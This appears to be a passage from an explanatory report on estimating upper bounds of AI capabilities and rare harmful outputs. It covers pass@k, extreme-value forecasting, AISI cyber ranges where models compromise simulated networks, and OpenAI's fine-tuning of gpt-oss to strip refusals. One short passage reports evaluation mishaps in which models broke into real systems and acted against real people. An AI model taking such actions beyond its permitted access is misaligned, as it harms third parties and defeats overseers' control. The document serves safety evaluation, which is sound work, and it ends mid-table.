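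Open-ended tasks are harder to score, because no program can check the answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. So a test can still include tasks that today's models fail, but each result depends on an expert's opinion.

When a model passes everything, the test stops giving an upper bound at all. Imagine 50 equally hard tasks. Under a standard model of testing, the chance of solving each one is:

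p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability and d is the difficulty of the tasks. Each extra point of θ − d multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. If p is the chance of solving one task, the chance of solving all 50 is p⁵⁰, which rises with θ, so a perfect score fits an extremely capable model better than a good one.

| Tasks solved | Lower 95% value of θ − d | Best estimate | Upper 95% value |
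|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 49 of 50 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| 50 of 50 | 2.8 | None | None |

A perfect score shows that the model's ability is at least 2.8 points above the difficulty of the tasks, but it sets no upper bound. The short earthquake catalogue likewise gave a confidence interval that extended to infinity. Adding tasks of the same difficulty would raise the lower bound if the model solved them all, but an upper bound requires tasks hard enough for the model to fail.

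Faulty questions make this problem worse by hiding it. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. If 3 of the 50 tasks above had wrong answers in the key, a model that solved every sound task would score 47. The formula would treat the three misses as real failures and return a finite upper value, even though the results on the 47 sound tasks don't support one.

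Epoch AI's index may show a trace of this. For GPT-4o, the interval reaches 10.5 points below the estimate and 2.3 above it. For the three highest-scoring models on a list that ends in December 2025, the interval extends further above the estimate than below it, and GPT-5.2's runs from 3.1 points below to 4.9 above. Three models are weak evidence, and the mix of benchmarks each one took could also produce the pattern. Still, the pattern is a problem for Kaplan's counter-proposal, because a limit set on a capability index would apply to the models whose scores are least certain on the high side.

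## Estimating rare successes and rare failures from limited samples

A perfect score sets no upper bound on a model's ability, but an unbroken run of failures does. If 300 independent attempts at a task all fail, the success rate per attempt is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. A model with a success rate of p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest rate that the record leaves open:

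p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 attempts this is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer.

The bound is weaker than it sounds because a deployed model gets far more than 300 attempts. If the true success rate is 1 in 10,000, a 300-attempt test will show no successes 97% of the time. Over 10,000 independent attempts, however, the model will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any success in 10,000 attempts is below 1%, testers would need about three million failures in a row.

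Most tests are much shorter than that. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Modified versions of the agent then made eight more runs at each of those 83 tasks and solved seven of them. The modifications may not have helped, since an agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each run still has a 43% chance of failing all eight.

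### Pass@k

Researchers describe the effect of repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For a task with success rate p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of pass@k over its tasks, so it depends on how success rates vary across tasks as well as on the average score. Suppose a model scores 10% on two benchmarks. On the first, it has a 10% chance of solving each task, while on the second it always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. With 100 attempts per task, it solves nearly every task on the first benchmark but still only 10% on the second.

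*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual estimate of pass@k as the share of all possible groups of k recorded attempts that contain a success. With one success in ten attempts, half of all groups of five contain it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. This method doesn't work when k is larger than the number of recorded attempts. For larger k, Kazdan and colleagues assume that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the recorded successes and failures. Their forecasts were much closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per task.

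The forecast still depends on the assumed curve. After 16 attempts, a task with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 looks almost the same as an impossible one, because the model will usually fail all 16 either way. Over 1,000 attempts, the model has a 63% chance of solving the difficult task at least once. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that adding tasks does not generally remove this ambiguity if each one still gets only 16 attempts.

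They measured the ambiguity on public data with 10,000 attempts per task. For a Llama 3 model on a set of programming problems, even an unlimited number of similar tasks with 16 attempts at each would have narrowed pass@1000 only to between 22% and 50%. The estimate from the full data was 29%. With 64 attempts per task, the range narrowed to almost a single value. On the same problems, the beta curve gave 28%, compared with 32% for a comparable estimate from the full data. This is a small error, but underestimating is the unsafe direction.

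A real test also has a limited number of tasks. With 16 attempts at each of 140 such problems, a 95% interval calculated without assumptions about the curve typically runs from 10% to nearly 100%, so its top end is not a useful upper bound.

### Forecasting the worst query

Much of the risk from a deployed model may come from a few unusual queries. Developers test on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test how badly a model would respond to the worst query in a much larger deployment.

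Jones and colleagues start by giving each query a probability instead of a pass or fail. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so every query has an "elicitation probability", the chance that a response shows the behaviour under study. Two queries that the model refused might have elicitation probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion. Sampling enough responses to tell them apart would take a lot of computation, so for most of their experiments the researchers chose one harmful target sentence per topic and calculated its probability directly, by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive token.

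Jones and colleagues then convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and rank the queries. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score is roughly the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest is roughly the level that one in 100 reaches. They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithms of these frequencies and fit a straight line. To forecast the worst of 100,000 queries, they extend the line to a frequency of 1 in 100,000 and convert the score back into a probability.

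On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent of the probability by the same factor, which is two-thirds in this invented example.

| Level that this share of queries reaches | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁹ | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |

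Nothing in the test came close to producing the harmful answer, but someone who sent the worst of 100,000 queries a few hundred times would probably get it.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. By its main theorem, if the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable pattern as the sample grows, that pattern must be one of three types. The Weibull type has a finite upper limit. The Fréchet type has no upper limit, and its probabilities decline slowly, as many statisticians think they do for rainfall. The Gumbel type lies between them, and its tail falls off exponentially, which produces the straight line.

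Jones and colleagues assume that their scores are of the Gumbel type, partly by analogy with the scaling laws for pretraining. Ten points are hardly enough to confirm that assumption, but the researchers could check their forecasts because they had generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models and the base versions of both.

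The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when going from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a bell curve fitted to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average.

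The method's estimates were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. That is fairly cautious for a central estimate, but a 95% upper bound should be too low only 5% of the time. The conformal method could use the errors on these 19 topics to calculate the extra margin needed, provided that the next topic resembles them.

A deployment can be risky even if no single query is. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of getting at least one target answer across up to 500,000 queries, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled 100 or 500 answers per query and counted any answer that contained a key term. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, but the probabilities were much higher and so easier to estimate.

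They expect the method to extend to billions of queries. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating across six factors of ten, but their experiments covered at most three.

### Importance sampling

Ordinary sampling takes tens of thousands of answers per query to estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which shows why testers might want to estimate such small probabilities. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

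| Model | One answer, using the likeliest tokens | 10,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figures in the right-hand column may be too high, because another AI model judged the answers. If that judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, a request that produced only harmless answers would still have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm over 10,000 answers.

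To reduce the cost, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, then correct for the alteration. If p(x) is the original model's probability of giving answer x, and q(x) is the altered copy's, the estimate from k samples is:

(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. For example, the altered copy might give harmful answers in 250 of 500 samples, each 5,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original. Each then counts as 1/5,000 of an answer, so the estimated rate of harmful answers from the original is 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000.

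The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. That comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples produced nothing harmful, so it barely tests the smallest estimates, some of which are below 1 in a billion. The formula is right on average, but a single estimate can be far too low if the altered copy rarely gives a kind of harmful answer that the original gives. Testers also need the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack.

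### Proven bounds for a single prompt

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer instead of estimating it. They treat all possible answers to one prompt as a tree that branches at every token. An algorithm searches for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. Any harmful branch it misses could only raise the total, so the true probability of harm is at least as high as the sum.

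This is only a lower bound. Proving an upper bound the same way would require finding harmless answers that together account for almost all the probability, and a long answer has far too many variants for that. Nazeri and colleagues instead get their upper bounds from ordinary sampling. For one prompt to Phi-4, the proven lower bound was 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the sampled upper bound was 26%. The upper bound is so high because there was only enough compute to sample about a dozen answers.

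### Agents that work in stages

Long tasks make sampling take even longer, since a single attempt can last hours. In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind proposed two shortcuts. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested them on models of that time and found that both gave estimates that were too low.

The milestone method divides a task into stages, starts the agent at the beginning of each stage and multiplies the success rates to estimate the rate for the whole task. An agent that passes each of four stages half the time gets an estimate of 6%. Højmark and colleagues compared such estimates with 100 complete runs on each of ten highly sequential tasks, a choice that should have favoured the method. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent passed every stage in order, the true rate fell outside the 97.5% interval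 for one task. It fell outside for seven tasks when they counted every correct final answer, because agents often reached the answer by another route.

The other shortcut uses a human expert, who reads through the model's suggestions at each step and picks the first useful one. If the expert picks suggestion number i, the estimate is divided by i × (i + 1), so even picking the first suggestion halves it. A model whose first suggestion was right at all ten steps of a task would get an estimate of 1 in 1,024, although it needed no help.

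In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what can be inferred about a long series of attempts when every test run at every stage has failed. They use a published result in which Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four stages. Suppose a developer wants 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the result supports that bound for a series of at least 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps its progress, the result supports it for only 10. An agent that saves its files may be closer to the second case.

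Both figures assume that an agent is never more likely to succeed in deployment than in the test, regardless of earlier outcomes. This assumption can fail when successes share a cause. Suppose an agent passes each of two stages in 1% of tests, always because a certain program happens to be installed. Multiplying the rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both at the first try, but the true chance is 1 in 100, because the agent passes both stages on any computer that has the program.

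### Variation between training runs

A forecast made before training has to cover differences between models trained the same way, as well as differences between one model's answers. A "seed" determines the random numbers that training starts from, and developers rarely train a large model twice to see how much the seed matters. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this on small models in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. At each of several sizes, they trained 200 copies of a network to add long numbers, using the same data and settings but different seeds, and then tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes, the copies split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, with few in between.

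They found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its last layers in 80 different ways and training it further. On the MMLU test, one group scored near zero and the other scored 25% or more. Guessing scores 25%, so the main difference was whether the model had learned to answer in the required format. All 80 copies of a model three times the size learned the format. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports abrupt, random gains during training in other small models, with ten seeds for each size.

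The training losses of the 80 copies formed a single smooth hump with no such split, so even a perfect forecast of a copy's loss would not have shown which group it would fall into.

A split like this also makes a bell curve a poor basis for a safety margin. Suppose 10% of training runs learn a dangerous skill and score 80% on a test of it, while the rest score 2%. The average is 9.8% and the standard deviation is 23.4 points, so the usual 95% formula gives an upper value of 48%. One run in ten would exceed it by more than 30 points. A developer who trained three such models would have a 73% chance of seeing none that learned the skill.

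Nobody has retrained a frontier model from scratch hundreds of times, so the size of this effect in frontier models is unknown. The effect matters less after training, because developers can test the specific model they produced.

### A fixed model and a reliable grader

Testing the finished model protects against a bad seed only while the model and its settings stay the same. Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to one prompt at two temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. A bound that holds at one setting may therefore fail at another, and an updated model needs a new test.

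A grader that misses harmful answers weakens the bound. If 300 answers all appear clean, the upper bound on the true rate is 1% with a perfect grader, but 2% with one that catches only half of the harmful answers. Jones and colleagues' target sentences have a similar weakness, because a model can give the same information in other words.

The formulas for repeated attempts also assume that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which a model learns from earlier failures, for example by correcting a program after reading the error message. A larger token budget can raise the success rate of every attempt.

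### When an opponent chooses the queries

Random testing puts an upper bound on how common harmful queries are in the population sampled, but not on how well the worst query works, which is what matters to someone who can choose what to send.

Suppose one query in 100,000 draws a harmful answer half the time and the others never do. A test of 300 random queries has only a 0.15% chance of finding a harmful answer, and 300 ordinary users sending one query each have the same chance of encountering one. An attacker who knows the bad query and sends it ten times has a 99.9% chance of getting a harmful answer. Larger random tests help only slowly. After 30,000 clean answers, up to 1 query in 10,000 could still reliably produce harm, which would be 100 million out of a trillion possible queries.

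Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective rewording. At those rates, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten tries is about 1 in 100,000 for the original and 88% for the rewording. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be somewhat too high, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner.

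Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst results among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. This was easier than facing an opponent, because the random split put versions of the same request in both groups.

Jones and colleagues likewise assume that testing and deployment draw on the same kind of queries. Their forecasts can cover an attacker who sends many queries like the testers', but the researchers say they did not study one who adapts to the model's answers. An attacker who has the model's weights can go further and retrain the model.

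Testers can instead search for the worst query, as an attacker would. Jones and colleagues point out that testers can miss a behaviour if they search in the wrong place or stop too early. The search can also turn up queries so unusual that no ordinary user would send them, though an attacker might.

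## Cyber ranges: capability under stated tools and compute

Testers can't try every query that an attacker might send, but they do control the tools, access, token budget and human help that a model gets. They can therefore report the furthest the model got under those stated conditions as an upper bound. The bound can be wrong if the testers elicited the model badly, and it stops applying once someone gives the model more than those conditions allow. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has some of the best evidence on how much additional resources can help, because it lets models attack simulated company networks with increasingly large budgets.

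### Capabilities and affordances

The idea goes back to *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, which Sharkey and colleagues at the evaluation company Apollo Research published in November 2023. They distinguished what an AI system could do in principle from its affordances. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses their definition of affordances as the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as internet access or permission to run code or prompt other AI systems. According to the playbook, a system's capabilities have some absolute limit, but how close it gets to that limit depends partly on its affordances.

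Nobody knows how to measure the absolute limit, but testers can observe what a model does with a given set of tools.

Sharkey and colleagues also described "reachable" capabilities, which a system can gain by using its existing affordances to get new ones. For example, a model that can only exchange messages might persuade a user to run a program for it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that advanced systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances. The envelope should therefore cover the affordances a model starts with and those it could plausibly obtain.

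An envelope is most useful when testers give the model more favorable conditions than it would have in real use. A model that fails with extra tools, a huge budget and no safeguards will usually also fail under tighter restrictions.

### The Last Ones

Most cybersecurity tests for AI models are "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must find and exploit one weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A real intrusion takes many steps across many machines. To test this, AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the attacker starts with some access and faces a chain of weaknesses to exploit.

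One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI scores a model by the average number of steps it completes per run. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

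The average is a central estimate, but someone setting a safety margin would care more about the three complete takeovers. Ten runs are too few to estimate their frequency precisely. At 95% confidence, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate as high as 61% under the same test conditions.

AISI did not treat the result as an upper bound, because Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per run. But the range was easier to attack than a well-defended network, since it had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

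Mythos Preview also failed to finish a second range, called Cooling Tower, but this bound soon became outdated. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version of the same model became the first to complete both ranges.

### More tokens, higher scores

Testers limit a model's inference compute, the number of tokens it may use on a task, mostly to save money. This limit used to matter little, because models got stuck early and extra tokens were wasted. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that models released around November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only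 when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

The token budget can have a large effect on a safety margin. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates models' time horizons on cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. A developer with a danger threshold of 8 hours would have passed these models at the smaller budget and failed them at the larger one.

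Small budgets distort the results in this way because longer tasks need more tokens and so are cut off first. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. At 2.5 million, every model would have scored zero completions, and the test could not have shown whether a model was unable to finish or just ran out of tokens.

The token budget also affects forecasts. For models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months at the 2.5-million-token limit, and the next two leading models were well above that trend. But according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, success rates without the limit would be so high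 that AISI could no longer estimate the horizon reliably.

### Where the curve flattens

If a model's score stopped rising with more tokens, testers would have some reason to think they had found its limit. McFadyen and colleagues looked for such plateaus on seven benchmarks. This table shows the average gain on five of them when the token budget rose from the top of the usual range to a much higher cap. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

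| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
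| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores seem to improve little with a larger budget, but the budget rose by only 37%, and the scores were still climbing. HealthBench scores stayed almost flat even with 625 times as many tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and little when feedback is weak or missing.

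McFadyen and colleagues judged whether a curve had flattened by comparing the score at the token limit with the score at half the limit. They called a curve flat if it gained less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million is gaining 3 points per doubling, or about 10 per tenfold increase. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, none of the ten models had flattened at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, two of the five had flattened, the oldest at a low score and the newest, Mythos Preview, when it was already completing most of the steps.

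Even a flat curve shows a plateau only for the setup tested. McFadyen and colleagues used simple methods throughout and call their results a conservative lower bound, because a better-designed agent might keep improving where theirs stopped.

The total number of tokens also does not fully describe the envelope. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers added 25 points when they learned whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they did not. On HealthBench, splitting the same total budget among ten separate attempts and keeping the best raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. Feedback and repeated attempts are often both realistic in a cyberattack, because an intruder can usually see whether something worked and try again if it did not.

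### Tools and setup

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) estimated the size of such improvements before long-running agents existed. It reviewed techniques that developers apply after the main training, such as better prompting, tool use and choosing the best of several answers. It expressed each technique's benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve the score as much. Most of the gains were greater than 5, and some were greater than 20. Fine-tuning a model to use the techniques typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training.

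A rule that covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would not cover a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵. But with a technique equivalent to five times the training compute, that model could perform a given task as well as an unimproved model at the threshold. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results instead of new experiments, and each gain applied to particular tasks, so the factors cannot simply be multiplied together. Their figures are best read as early evidence that training compute alone does not determine the upper bound of a model's capability.

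Setup still makes a large difference to the strongest models' scores. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% with the standard setup. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the results, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

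The standard setup is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same treatment. But it is the wrong choice for an upper bound, since a margin based on 70.3% would have been almost 30 points short for the same model.

### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The simulated company follows many recommended security practices, and nobody planted a way in.

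AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

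GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which puts its success rate under these conditions at 78% or more, with 95% confidence. A perfect score gives no upper bound below 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol's record does support an upper bound, but only for that model. The Decoder reports that Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, so it was already a strong attacker, but its failures on Zero Energy did not indicate that its successors would succeed every time.

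*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The cheapest reported success cost about $50. A limit of 50 million tokens, which was generous in March, would have stopped at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs before they succeeded.

AISI published a long list of conditions. The right-hand column below gives their likely effect on the models' success rate, compared with an attack on a real company.

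| Condition of the test | Likely effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | Higher than an ordinary user would get, but about right for someone who can get round the safeguards |
| Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion | Higher |
| One standard protection was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Higher |
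| A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended | Higher |
| The goal was narrow and clearly stated | Higher |
| The network was small and tidy, with no real users and no neglected old systems | Probably lower, since careless people and old systems are common weak points |
| The models had no human guidance, and AISI did not try every possible agent design or a larger budget | Lower |

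Most of these conditions made the attack easier, so the two Astra models' successes do not show that either could defeat a company with a good security team watching. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are stronger evidence because it failed despite these advantages. However, the conditions in the last two rows weaken the evidence from a failure. A skilled person steering Sol might have helped it succeed, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

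The setup error complicates any argument that depends on an envelope, because the network AISI built let the models start from a better position than it had specified. AISI found and reported this mistake, which made the test easier. A mistake that made the test harder, such as a broken tool, could make a capable model look safe.

Mistakes of this kind can also have consequences outside the test. In 2026, misconfigured cyber evaluations connected Claude models to the internet after the models had been told they were in a simulation, and the models broke into real systems. In a separate incident, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people and systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring it added before resuming most of its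 tests.

### The bound moves as prices fall

A compute limit stated in tokens stays the same from year to year, but an attacker's limit is usually money, and the same amount of money buys more tokens as prices fall.

AISI illustrates the effect of a larger budget with a model that solves 5% of tasks using 2 million tokens and might solve 30% using 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points for a 25-fold increase, or about 18 points for each tenfold increase. If the trend continued, the score would be:

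score = 30 + 18 × log₁₀(tokens ÷ 50 million)

Suppose the danger threshold is 60%, tokens cost $2 per million (slightly less than in GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy), and the developer wants to cover attackers who can spend $1,000 per task. At today's price, those attackers can buy 500 million tokens and reach 48%, which leaves a margin of 12 percentage points.

| Price per million tokens | Tokens for $1,000 | Score |
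|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 500 million | 48% |
| $1.00 | 1 billion | 53% |
| $0.50 | 2 billion | 59% |
| $0.25 | 4 billion | 64% |

Each halving of the price adds 5.4 points. If the price halved every year, the margin would disappear in a little over two years, even with no change to the model. An attacker with about $4,600 to spend could reach 60% immediately. The developer therefore needs to state when the bound expires and how large an attacker's budget it covers.

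The example extends the line to 80 times the largest budget in AISI's illustration. The score cannot pass 100%, so the line must eventually flatten, and if it flattens early, the true margin is larger than the table shows. But budgets of this size are plausible. AISI mentions a test by Epoch AI in which a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software and made progress that earlier models could not.

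A small budget may not be the cheapest way to succeed. Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that work. If a model succeeds once in 100 runs at $5 each, a success costs $500. If it succeeds once in 5 runs at $40 each, a success costs $200, so a sensible attacker would choose the longer runs. AISI found that cost per success first falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. The budget at which this cost is lowest is a reasonable minimum for an envelope, but not a maximum, since a government might not care about the cost.

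New models also change the bound. The median cost of compromising Zero Energy was about 60% lower with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra.

### Who can enforce the envelope

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can enforce many of the limits on users. It decides which tools the model can use, counts tokens, monitors requests and can close accounts. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky.

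These controls are valuable, but they let some requests through. If each disguised request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten would succeed 59% of the time, unless the monitoring caught the user first. The company also sees only accounts, and one person may have several. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the National Cyber Security Centre's warning that attackers use "illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models without the developer's permission.

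A cap on tokens is especially hard to use as a safeguard. Compromising Zero Energy took about 73 million tokens, and a programmer who leaves a coding agent running for a day or two could plausibly use as many. A limit low enough to stop the attack would also stop a lot of ordinary work, so the host has to judge what the tokens are being used for.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, or someone steals them, nobody can enforce any of this. Users can run the model on their own computers, with any tools they like, for as long as they can pay for the electricity. They can switch off the monitoring, and the developer cannot recall the copies. An accurate envelope for an open model would have to include the most tools and compute that any user could supply, now or later, including agent software that nobody has written yet.

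So limits on hosted models mainly provide a delay. The Decoder reports that on The Last Ones, open models are about seven months behind the leading closed ones and cost a fraction as much to run. AISI cautions that this kind of gap does not show whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps. If they do, a bound that depends on a host's controls would last for months rather than years. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further, which limits on tools or tokens do not cover.

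## Fine-tuning a model to find its worst case

OpenAI faced this problem in the summer of 2025, when it was preparing to release the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Tests of the version it planned to publish would have revealed little about what other people could turn it into. So Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, played the attacker first. They took the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and measured the result. They call this malicious fine-tuning. (Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model.)

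### How OpenAI trained the model

The OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with skilled engineers, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They assumed that this attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. That assumption depends on the expertise required and the cost of the research before a final training run, because the cost of the run alone would not rule it out. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

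Wallace and colleagues first removed the model's refusals. They used reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with little loss of general ability.

The researchers then tried to make the model more capable. For biology, they trained it to answer specialist questions and find mistakes in laboratory procedures, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with access to a browser and a command line. They blocked websites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

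### The results

The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers also tested three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, without malicious training.

The fine-tuned model outscored o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored below it on the other three. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts on OpenAI's own tests.

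| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Higher |
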